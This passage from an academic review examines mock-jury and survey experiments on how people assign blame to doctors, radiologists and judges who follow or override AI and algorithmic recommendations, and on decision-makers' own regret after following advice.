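| Rejected nonstandard advice | The AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.21 | 4.82 | 4.55 |
| Rejected standard advice | Both | 3.87 | 4.48 | 4.21 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

A rule based only on standard care is off by 0.61 points for every average, and one based only on the AI's advice is off by 0.34. A rule that subtracts 0.95 points for each departure from standard care or from the AI's advice matches the averages in the top and bottom rows and is off by 0.27 in the two middle rows. Two norms of similar weight therefore describe these judgments better than either norm alone.

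Letting the weights differ improves the fit further:

$$\text{rating} = 5.77 - 0.68\,S - 1.22\,A$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the doctor gave nonstandard treatment, $A$ is 1 if the doctor rejected the AI's advice, and each is 0 otherwise. The formula reproduces all four averages to two decimal places. With only three adjustable numbers, a close fit was not guaranteed. It fits because the two penalties are additive. Giving nonstandard treatment lowered the average by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it, and rejecting the AI's advice lowered it by 1.22 points whichever treatment the AI had recommended.

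Most people seem to have weighed standard care and the AI together. Two groups, one that cared only about standard care and one that cared only about the AI, could have produced a similar average, but then ratings of the two doctors in the middle rows should have clustered at opposite ends of the scale. The ratings formed a single cluster, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint for importance.

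The mock jurors' ratings in the two middle rows differed by 0.54 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.77. Tobia and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the rows as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.9 points, so the result passed their test. Passing meant only that the difference was not large; it was still reliably greater than zero, so the jurors did not weigh the two equally.

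The advice-accuracy confound may explain why rejecting the AI lowered the doctor's ratings more than nonstandard treatment did, since the 1.22-point drop includes any penalty for ignoring advice that was right. The 0.68-point drop for nonstandard treatment does not have this problem, because it comes from comparing two doctors who both accepted wrong advice or two who both rejected right advice. The evidence that jurors treat standard care as a norm is therefore cleaner than the evidence that they treat the AI's recommendation as one. However, the nonstandard dose was five times the usual one, so some participants may have marked the doctor down because the dose sounded dangerous, and not just because it was unusual.

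Another result does suggest that participants saw accepting the advice as normal. When they rated whether most physicians in the same situation would have made the same decision, their answers followed the same pattern as the ratings of reasonableness. But people who think a decision was sensible tend to assume that others would have made it, and the story told all participants that the hospital used the system routinely. Tobia and colleagues expect jurors to favour accepting AI recommendations even more as AI becomes more common.

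### German jurors and German doctors

Tacconelli (2023), in *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, repeated the experiment with 1,188 American adults and extended it to 1,367 German adults and 198 physicians. In Germany, professional judges decide malpractice cases without lay juries and rely heavily on medical experts, so the physicians' opinions are arguably more relevant there than those of lay adults.

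In all three groups, accepting standard advice from the AI protected the doctor, and Tacconelli reports that this protection disappeared when the advice was nonstandard. German laypeople gave consistently lower ratings than Americans, and physicians were much more lenient than either. The physicians' answers matter because colleagues often judge a doctor's override long before a court does.

A difference can go undetected because it doesn't exist or because the sample is too small. The 198 physicians were split among four versions, with about 50 in each. An experiment of that size would detect a gap as big as the one Tobia and colleagues found with nonstandard advice ($d$ = 0.31) only about a third of the time. The American sample had nearly 300 people per version and should have detected it about 95% of the time, if few of them dropped out. The missing difference among Americans is therefore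 some evidence that the two norms carry more equal weight than in the original study, but its absence among physicians is very weak evidence.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, which appears to be a later report of the same research, reports that the story introduced the AI as the hospital's default system, in routine use and not new or experimental. The word "default" could make following the recommendation seem like the expected course, as the wording of a question did for Kahneman's blackjack players. Every participant read this version, so the experiment can't show how jurors would judge a doctor who overrode a tool that the hospital was only trying out.

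### From a rating to a verdict

A doctor with a low rating would not necessarily lose a lawsuit. The doctor who rejected the AI's nonstandard advice got the second-lowest average, but would probably have the stronger legal defence of the two doctors in the middle rows. If both sides agree that the doctor gave standard care, an American judge can end the case without a jury decision. A doctor can also defend a less common treatment by showing that a respectable minority of the profession uses it. The jurors' preference for following the AI would matter mainly where experts disagree about what standard care is.

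Jurors in a malpractice trial hear expert testimony, receive instructions from the judge and deliberate, but Tobia and colleagues' participants did none of these things. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

All the participants also knew that the treatment had caused harm. A doctor choosing whether to override does not know this yet and has to consider how likely harm is in the first place:

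$$P(\text{harm and liability}) = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{liability} \mid \text{harm})$$

Overriding an AI can be legally safer for a doctor even if jurors judge a failed override more harshly. In an invented example, following a recommendation carries a 10% risk of harm and, if harm occurs, a 20% risk of liability, for a combined risk of 2%. A doctor with good reasons to think the AI is wrong might cut the risk of harm to 4% by overriding it. Even if the risk of liability after harm then doubles to 40%, the combined risk falls to 1.6%. Tobia and colleagues make the same point without figures, and add that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh any legal advantage of following the AI.

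Their study also did not include a doctor who worked without AI, so it cannot show whether accepting the advice lowers a doctor's legal risk, rejecting it raises that risk, or both. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a radiology experiment that adds this comparison.

Legal advice to doctors has so far changed little. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Gerke still called it safest to use AI "as a confirmatory tool", but expected jurors to become more sympathetic to doctors who follow it as it becomes more accurate and more widely used. (The accompanying summary of Tobia and colleagues' study mistakenly describes the advice the doctors followed as correct.) In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of AI tools for physicians, one interviewee thought that departing from medical guidelines on an AI's recommendation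 carried the same legal risk as doing so on another physician's opinion. On that view, the profession's guidelines remain the norm even when doctors consult an AI.

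## Mock-jury experiments on radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag on a scan and misses an abnormality is in much the same position as Dr. Overton. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues presented such cases to members of the public in two experiments, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and *Nature Health* in 2026. The first experiment included a comparison case in which the radiologist worked without AI, which Tobia and colleagues did not have.

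In that experiment, 652 American adults read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Another 682 read about one who missed a cancer in a patient who died after treatment was delayed. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it, with or without a figure for how often the AI is wrong. Everyone then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

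Anyone who answered "no" was siding with the patient or the patient's family. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports these percentages:

| What participants read about the AI | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
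| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The 1% figure is a *false omission rate*, the share of an algorithm's negative results that are wrong. The 50% figure is a false discovery rate.

When participants knew nothing about error rates, the AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist more than its agreement helped. Compared with no AI, disagreement raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the bleed story (*p* = 0.01) and 14 in the cancer story. Agreement lowered it by 6 and 2 points, though either drop could be due to chance. Averaged over both stories, agreement lowered the share by about 4 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 12-point reduction to a 4-point increase (assuming groups of equal size). Agreement may therefore help the radiologist somewhat, but probably less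 than disagreement hurts.

Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern when judges evaluated auditors, but Pezzo and Pezzo found the opposite when participants evaluated doctors. So it isn't a general rule that overriding adds blame while following leaves it unchanged.

### Was the bleed there to be seen?

The AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist and wrong whenever it agreed, so the effect of disagreement can't be separated from the effect of the AI's accuracy. Adding a group without AI doesn't solve this problem.

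When a radiologist misses an abnormality, the confound can also affect how difficult jurors think the scan was. Jurors have to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, but they can't read the scan themselves. They may reasonably conclude that the bleed was visible if software found it, or that it may have been hard to see if the software missed it too. They might treat the flag as evidence in this way even if the radiologist had never known about it.

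An experimenter could test this by having the AI's result arrive after the radiologist had signed the report. If the penalty remained, it could not be because the radiologist had overridden the AI or neglected a warning. Results can arrive this late in practice. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely using an AI brain-bleed detector. Several complained that its output sometimes came too late to use, and some worried about their liability if it appeared after they had signed off, including one who wrote that it could "frame" them.

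### Why error rates helped the radiologist

In the bleed story, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false cut the share siding against the radiologist by 24 percentage points. This drop is hard to explain if the flag hurts the radiologist only by recording a ready-made alternative, because both versions included the flag. In the cancer story, the same information changed the share by only 6 points, which could easily be chance.

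We would expect this reduction if people treat the flag as evidence, but norm theory can explain it too. When half of the flags are false, a competent radiologist has to dismiss many of them, so overriding is part of the job. The researchers told participants only how accurate the AI was, but this may also have changed how normal the override seemed.

A false discovery rate of 50% is realistic even for a useful tool. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports a test on 432 brain scans from an emergency department, 52 of which showed bleeding. The AI flagged 51 of those and 39 others, so 43% of its flags were false. It missed one bleed among the 342 scans it did not flag. A flagged scan was therefore almost 200 times as likely to show a bleed as an unflagged one.

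If participants had understood this, they should have thought it worse to dismiss a flag with a 50% chance of being right than to miss the bleed with no warning. But in the bleed story, they sided against the radiologist slightly less often than when there was no AI (48.8% vs. 56.3%). The interval around that difference runs from about 20 points lower to 5 points higher, which is consistent with a small remaining penalty but not with one as large as the original 17 points. Many participants probably took "half its flags are wrong" to mean that the flag was worth little.

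The figure might have mattered less in the cancer story because a false alarm would do less harm there. Following up a suspicious spot in the chest usually means more tests, so even an unreliable flag may seem worth checking. In the stroke story, acting on a false flag could have delayed or prevented treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. Bernstein and colleagues suggest more generally that participants saw the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

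Participants' response to the false omission rate is better evidence of what they were thinking. According to Brown University, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the groups in which the AI found the abnormality, but not those in which it missed it. A juror who believed the AI was infallible would have taken its all-clear as a strong excuse for the radiologist, and learning that it was fallible should have weakened that excuse. Instead, the share siding against the radiologist in the bleed story fell from 50% to 34% when participants were told the false omission rate.

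The researchers propose that any mention of an AI's imperfection primes people to forgive human mistakes too, which would explain the effect of disclosing either kind of error rate. The effect could also arise if people weigh the AI's output as evidence and had assumed that the AI was wrong about one time in ten in either direction. An all-clear that is wrong only 1% of the time is more reliable than they had assumed, which makes the radiologist's agreement easier to defend and the bleed seem harder to spot. A flag that is wrong half the time is less reliable than they had assumed, so the radiologist's decision to disregard it is also easier to defend.

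Different error rates would separate these explanations. Suppose participants learned that only 1% of the AI's flags were false. If any mention of imperfection primes them, they should have more sympathy for a radiologist who dismissed a flag, but if they weigh the evidence, they should have less. The two explanations would predict the same difference for a radiologist who agreed with the AI's all-clear if participants learned that 20% of its all-clears were wrong.

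In an earlier study by Lowe and colleagues, jurors treated an auditor's override differently depending on how reliable the decision aid was. Together with the bleed story, this is fairly good evidence that people consider whether the advice deserved attention and don't simply punish anyone who departed from it. It is weaker evidence that they work out how much attention it deserved.

### Reading the scan twice

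The second experiment kept the AI's flag, the miss and the harm the same and changed only how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, describes a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The treating doctor needed to know whether the patient's brain was bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after getting the drug.

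Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with the flag, and had reached the same conclusion both times. In the single-interpretation group, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the other group. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

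Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, points out that 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided against the radiologist without AI in the earlier study. An early reading might therefore cancel the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. But the second study had no group without AI, and comparing groups from separate studies is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. The comparison is more credible because the single-reading result (75%) is close to the 72.9% who sided against the radiologist in the earlier study when the AI found the bleed.

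Carey also suggests that jurors penalized a radiologist who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. That can't be right as stated, because the radiologist rejected the AI's flag in both versions. Since the radiologist did make a decision, the result also provides little evidence about whether people object when a professional gives up the duty to decide.

The idea that people look for a justification fits better. Two readings suggest more care than one, and Reb and Connolly found that people expected less regret after a careful decision. Mock jurors may be lenient toward someone else's careful decision for a similar reason. They were more lenient here even though the radiologist missed the bleed twice, which jurors who were mainly assessing skill might have held against the radiologist.

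The prediction is less definite if jurors treat the recommendation as evidence. The AI's flag was equally informative in both versions, but only a reading done before the radiologist saw the flag is independent of it, so a juror could give that radiologist's opinion more weight. However, two readings of one scan by the same person are much less informative than readings by two people, because whatever made the radiologist miss the bleed the first time may well do so again. A careful juror should have made some allowance for the extra reading, but it is unclear why it should make a 22-point difference.

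### Can norm theory explain the second result?

The result is hard to explain with a purely counterfactual account of blame. In both versions, the radiologist overrode the same correct warning, and heeding it would have kept the patient off the drug. If overriding is the exception, it is the exception in both. An account based only on whether a better alternative existed, or whether the radiologist departed from the AI's advice, therefore predicts no difference between the versions.

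A defender of norm theory could reply that jurors' judgments depend on how easily the alternative comes to mind, and that a first reading without the flag changes how easily it does. If the radiologist looks at the scan only after seeing the flag, the flag is the starting point and reporting no bleeding is a departure from it. But if the radiologist has already reported no bleeding, that report becomes the starting point, and changing it, rather than keeping it, would seem like the departure.

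The defender could also say that the single reading gives jurors more ways to imagine a better outcome. Jurors can think "if only the radiologist had heeded the AI" in both versions, but "if only the radiologist had taken another look" comes to mind more easily when the radiologist looked only once.

These replies are reasonable, but both came after the result. Before the experiment, norm theory could also have predicted the opposite, because jurors might have seen reading the scan twice as unusual, and the second reading gave them another chance to imagine the radiologist spotting the bleed. Since norm theory can explain either result, the experiment gives it little support unless someone measures the thoughts the theory relies on.

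The researchers did not ask participants in either experiment to complete a sentence beginning "If only…" or to say how often radiologists dismiss such flags. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the second study did not explore the reasons for its result.

The design also changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the flag. According to the preprint, the early opinion alone may account for the benefit. A third version could have the radiologist read the scan twice, both times after seeing the flag. This should help the radiologist nearly as much as the original double reading if participants reward care, but much less if the benefit comes from having an earlier diagnosis to stick to.

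In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between the legal protection of a second reading and the time it takes, and leaves each practice to decide how to balance them. According to Carey, Virtual Radiologic, an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, runs its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI and the radiologist disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the original radiologist, who decides whether to change the report. Each radiologist therefore forms an opinion before the AI can influence it, and the extra work is limited to cases where the two disagree.

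### What jurors know about ordinary practice

Before reading the case in the second study, participants learned what a duty of care means. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) quotes the instruction that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". Under this instruction, jurors have to compare the radiologist with a descriptive norm. But the case didn't describe what radiologists ordinarily do when an AI flags a scan and they see nothing wrong, so participants had to guess.

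They may have guessed wrong. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, 33 of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. The survey measured attitudes at one organisation using one product, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag may still recheck the scan because of it. But the answers suggest that dismissing a flag is ordinary for radiologists. If so, the public could be punishing them for breaking a norm that radiologists do not have, or for something else.

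About a third of the same radiologists (21 of 65) nevertheless felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. Baird argues in Penn State's article that this kind of fear discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI even when they should. Patients then go through unnecessary scans, tests and worry.

### From a vignette to a courtroom

Jurors in a real malpractice trial would hear much of what these participants had to guess. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* explains, and the jury decides whose account of reasonable practice is more persuasive. A defence expert could testify that radiologists dismiss false flags every day, and the patient's expert could show jurors the bleed on the scan. Either expert could influence jurors more than the AI influenced these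 participants.

Opposing lawyers would also argue over the error rates. Participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false heard only the figure that helped the radiologist. The patient's lawyer could reply that, if an AI had both of the study's error rates, a flagged scan would be 50 times as likely to show a bleed as an unflagged one. No participant saw both error rates, so the 24-point benefit of disclosure may be larger than a defendant could expect in court.

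Deliberation could widen or shrink the differences. Among juries of twelve drawn at random from people like the participants in the bleed story, about 92% would start with at least seven jurors on the patient's side if the AI had found the bleed, compared with about 56% if there had been no AI. If juries tended to adopt the view of their initial majority, the gap between the two cases would grow from 17 points for individuals to 36 points for juries. Discussion might instead lead jurors to question what the flag proves. These experiments don't show which would happen.

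Real cases may soon provide better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. If jurors reward visible care, a written reason for dismissing a flag might protect a radiologist as well as a second reading does, and take much less time. Bernstein and colleagues' two experiments did not compare radiologists who left such a note with those who did not.

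## Survey experiments on judges who reject a risk score

Many American judges must win elections, and a defendant who kills someone after a judge releases him makes headlines. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019), the legal scholar Harry Surden considered how this affects judges who use risk scores, which are algorithmic estimates of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant reoffends, critics can point to a precise-looking number that the judge overrode. Surden concluded that it is safer for the judge to adopt the recommendation and cite the score as justification.

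Rejecting the algorithm should therefore increase blame after a bad outcome, and following it should reduce blame. Both predictions apply even if judges don't routinely follow scores, as long as the score is on record. Critics can then point to the alternative it recommended, and a judge who followed it can use it as an excuse.

### Seven versions of a drunk-driving case

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both predictions in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Their story is nearly the same as Surden's, though they hadn't come across that passage when they designed their experiment. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then has another drunk-driving accident and kills a pedestrian.

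In one version, the judge decides without advice. In the other six, the advice comes from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The judge either agrees with a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. In all seven versions, the judge makes the same decision and the pedestrian dies in the same way.

American adults in two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. Compared with the judge who had no advice, the judge who rejected the algorithm's advice got roughly half a point more blame (about 6% of the scale), and the judge who followed it got about 0.8 points more (about 9%). Rejecting the advice increased blame, as Surden expected, but following it also did.

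The source of the advice (the algorithm, the probation officer or both) also made no reliable difference. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had wrongly recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. No version changed how likely they were to vote for the judge.

All six kinds of advice raised blame by similar amounts, between 5.3% and 9%. Perhaps people think a judge who had help has less of an excuse. The wording may also explain the increase, because Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they phrased the versions with advice differently from the version without it. Comparing the judge who followed the algorithm with the judge who rejected it largely avoids this problem, and showed no significant difference in blame.

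This null result is more surprising given the advice-accuracy confound, which should have made rejection look worse even to people who did not know what judges normally do with risk scores. Either participants cared little about the warning, or something about following the algorithm bothered them just as much.

In March 2022, the researchers ran a second study with 1,423 participants and only three versions: the judge received no advice, followed the algorithm or rejected it. Following and rejecting the algorithm both raised blame again, but by less, and neither effect was statistically significant. Based on the published figures, following the algorithm raised blame by about 2.6% of the scale, less than a third of the earlier estimate. A reasonable guess is that the average effects are real but too small to matter much to a judge.

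### People who trust experts

The averages don't show how blame varied with participants' trust in experts. Participants in the second study reported how much they distrusted seven kinds of experts. Their answers were almost unrelated to how much they blamed a judge who decided alone. When the judge rejected the algorithm, however, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed it, they assigned about 17% less, though that difference could be due to chance.

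According to Ozer and colleagues, only a minority of participants trusted experts enough to blame a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice more than a judge who received no advice. This minority was probably not tiny, since average blame rose slightly. Many of the others may have thought the judge was right to ignore the algorithm, even after someone had died.

This is evidence against the idea that a recommendation increases blame just by leaving an alternative on record. Everyone who judged the rejection had read the same recommendation, so the alternative should also have come to mind for people who distrust experts. The increase seems to depend on whether the observer thinks the recommendation deserved attention.

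It is less clear whether a norm is involved. The researchers expected people who trust experts to see agreement with the algorithm as natural and justifiable. "Natural" suggests that people expect judges to follow the algorithm, while "justifiable" suggests that its advice gives the judge a good reason. Either the expectation or the reason could produce the result, and the researchers didn't ask participants what judges usually do.

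In the first study, greater trust in algorithms went with slightly less blame for a judge who followed the advice, but had no detectable relationship with blame for a judge who rejected it. If participants were treating the recommendation as evidence, those with greater trust should also have blamed the judge more for rejecting it. One possible reason they didn't is that the story described the algorithm as designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts, so participants may have seen the judge as defying those people rather than a machine.

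### Giving up the duty to judge

The researchers also asked participants whose evaluation the decision reflected and whose it should have reflected. When the judge followed the algorithm, participants were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. Those who said so also blamed the judge more. In the researchers' analysis, this view accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm but did not explain blame for rejecting it. One participant said of judges that "they hold the office".

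This tentatively supports the account in which observers object to a professional who gives up the duty to decide. The finding concerns only two-thirds of an effect that was already very small. Participants also answered these questions after learning about the death, so some may have blamed the judge first and found a reason afterwards. Ozer and colleagues warn that the result is not especially robust.

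In the story outline, the judge only "agrees" with the algorithm, which could mean that the judge studied the file and reached the same conclusion, or glanced at the screen and signed. To find out which judge participants had in mind, a researcher could add a version in which the judge writes down a decision before seeing the recommendation. If people object to deference, that judge should get less blame, much like the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

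People seem to blame humans less when a machine has more control. In three survey experiments about drone strikes that kill civilians by mistake, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*) found that blame on the human operator fell as the machine's autonomy rose. The judge in the drunk-driving story keeps full authority over the sentence, which may be why a bad recommendation was no excuse.

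Experiments on government errors give mixed results. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. But in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by humans. Both experiments concern organisations, and an agency that chose to install an algorithm is in a different position from an official who received its advice.

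### Why judges fared differently from doctors and auditors

Mock jurors often punished auditors and radiologists for rejecting correct advice. Part of the contrast could come from how researchers asked the question. A yes-or-no verdict can turn a modest shift in opinion into a large change in percentages, because people near the dividing line switch sides.

We can check this roughly by assuming that blame follows a bell curve and that jurors vote against a radiologist when their blame passes some threshold. In the experiment on a missed brain bleed, the AI's disagreement raised the share voting against the radiologist from 56.3% to 72.9%, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. In the first study, rejecting the algorithm increased blame for the judge by about 0.19 standard deviations. That shift would have added about 7 percentage points in the bleed case, compared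 with the 17 observed. The estimates are imprecise, but the format of the question probably isn't the whole explanation.

It also can't explain why following an algorithm helped doctors in some experiments and never helped the judge. People may value discretion more in judges than in doctors. Medicine has a long history of tests and scoring systems, and patients want the right diagnosis however the doctor gets it. Sentencing is partly a moral decision about what somebody deserves, which a prediction of future crime does not determine. Judges seem protective of this role. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a National Judicial College survey of 369 judges, in which 65% saw AI as a useful tool against bias but thought it should never completely replace a judge's discretion.

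Another difference is that the judge was trying to predict the future. Jurors can infer that a brain bleed was visible if an AI correctly flagged it, but when an algorithm recommends prison and the defendant later kills someone, the death does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Ozer and colleagues asked participants how often the judge should have made the correct decision. Those who read about a rejected warning gave, if anything, lower answers than those who read about a judge with no advice, so the warning doesn't seem to have made the mistake look more avoidable. The driver in the story is also a more obvious culprit than the judge, having chosen to drink and drive again.

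The algorithm's reliability may also have mattered, as it did to Lowe and colleagues' jurors. The outline of the drunk-driving story gives no accuracy figure, so participants had to guess. But many of the people who judged the radiologist had no error rates either, and they still penalized the override. Missing figures could explain the contrast only if the public assumes that software is better at reading scans than at predicting crime. This is plausible, given the publicity about racial bias in COMPAS, a widely used program for scoring defendants. Researchers could test this explanation by including the algorithm's track record in the story.

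### Is following a risk score normal?

If participants didn't think judges usually follow risk scores, norm theory gives no reason to expect a penalty for rejecting one, and the small average effect would be compatible with the theory. Tobia and colleagues told their mock jurors that the hospital used its AI system routinely, but the outline of the judge's story contains no such statement about the risk score.

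Risk scores are common in American courts, though estimates of how common are hard to reconcile. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) states that most courts use them to judge whether defendants awaiting trial will flee or be rearrested. Kennedy and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 11 states, plus 178 counties in other states, that use algorithms to assess criminal risk. Even the higher estimate concerns decisions before trial, while the judge in the experiment was passing sentence. Neither estimate measures how often judges follow the scores.

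People who work in the justice system may have different norms from the public. Kennedy and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,019 people who had experience in law enforcement or legal work. When forecasting whether someone would reoffend, participants relied more on an algorithm's advice than on advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When choosing a sentence, they gave the algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but less than they gave advice from a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. They relied on the algorithm to this extent despite expressing doubts about AI. A judge's colleagues might therefore find it odd to ignore a score even when voters would be happy with that decision, although the experiments did not measure blame.

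Other professionals seem more willing to disregard an algorithm. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023) summarizes a study in which police officers stuck with their intuition when a predictive system's recommendation contradicted it. They trusted the system only when it confirmed what they already thought, even when the recommendation came with an explanation, so overriding it was hardly an exception for them.

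The norm may also depend on the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, one reason they gave was that the algorithm put too much weight on the past. Rejecting a score of, say, 19 out of 20 might therefore be a clear departure from routine even where rejecting a 10 is not. Surden's prediction is about a high score, but the outline of Ozer and colleagues' story mentions only a recommendation. An experiment that varied the score while keeping the outcome the same would match Surden's prediction more closely.

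Judges may act on Surden's prediction even if it is wrong. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting a recommendation to protect their reputations. A survey whose respondents read alone may also understate the danger to judges, because it leaves out the newspaper or election opponent who would keep repeating the score.

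### When the advice isn't a prediction

In every version of the judge's story, the accuracy of the advice is tied to the judge's choice. Moral advice avoids this problem because a recommendation to share money fairly cannot turn out to be true or false. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether decision-makers followed or defied advice to be selfish or generous, and whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

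Participants punished selfish behaviour more when the advice had been to act generously. Defying advice can therefore count against someone even when no prediction has come true. But the result doesn't cleanly show that following advice is the norm, because a selfish choice also looks more deliberate when the person has just read a plea for generosity and can't claim to have overlooked the other option. Unlike the people punished here, the judge had no selfish motive for granting probation.

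As in the judge's story, people in this experiment reacted to an algorithm's advice much as they reacted to a person's. When the decision-maker had followed the advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, a difference of two or three points with averages between about 35 and 38. They did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI. When the decision-maker had defied generous advice, its source made no detectable difference to responsibility.

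AI can also affect how people judge humans without recommending anything. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports an experiment on job recruitment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who had AI in mind as a comparison became more critical of human decision-makers, while thinking about discrimination by human recruiters made people less worried about discrimination by AI. Such a comparison is close to a norm in Kahneman and Miller's sense. However, participants gave opinions about recruiters in general, not about recruiters who had rejected an algorithm's advice.

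## Experiments on the decision-maker's own regret

Unlike jurors and voters, who judge somebody else's decision, Dr. Overton made the decision and remembers what the examination seemed to show. Most of the regret experiments described so far asked people to imagine being in that position. Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah of Cornell University instead gave people a choice to make, someone else's opinion about it and, usually, a disappointing prize.

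Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* summarizes five studies published under the title *Kicking Yourself*. About 3,200 people took part, and four of the studies involved real money. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Some also heard from an adviser who knew no more than they did and recommended the worse lottery. In four of the studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

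Participants who followed the bad suggestion felt more to blame than those who had chosen alone, and they didn't blame the adviser more. Woolley and Sah attribute this to counterfactual thoughts. Participants thought about how they could have ignored the suggestion and taken the better lottery, which made them feel that they had been in control. The effect occurred whether or not they had asked for the suggestion. It disappeared if they rejected a poor suggestion or followed one that matched their own view.

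### When one's own judgment is the norm

Norm theory can explain this result if the norm is the participant's own first judgment. Anyone comparing the lotteries can see which is better, so taking that one is the obvious choice. Following the adviser then means making an unusual choice, and after a loss the participant can easily imagine having made the obvious one. Dr. Follett would be in the same position after deferring to the algorithm when an examination had suggested keeping the patient in.

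However, participants who followed the adviser had also made a worse decision. Most of those who chose alone presumably took the better lottery, so they could attribute a 10-cent prize to bad luck. People who knowingly take the worse lottery have reason to blame themselves whatever the norm is, and decision justification theory predicts the same result. A fairer test would use two equally good lotteries, ask participants which they prefer and then have the adviser recommend the other. Following the advice would still go against their own judgment, but it would not be a mistake.

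The adviser also knew nothing, so participants had no respectable justification for deferring. A professional can defend a bad decision by saying that they deferred to a tool that is right more often than they are. Participants could see which prizes were better, whereas a doctor can't see in the same way that a first impression is correct. The effect is therefore likely to be weaker when a professional follows a reliable algorithm, and it might disappear.

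The lottery studies also do not show how it feels to reject good advice. Participants who turned down the adviser and won 10 cents had little reason to think the adviser had been right, whereas Overton has reason to think so because the patient collapsed.

### Expecting the opposite

When people compared the options side by side in advance, they expected to feel less culpable if they followed someone's suggestion and it went wrong, but people who experienced one of the options felt more culpable. So a doctor who accepts a recommendation against their own judgment to avoid regret may end up feeling more regret.

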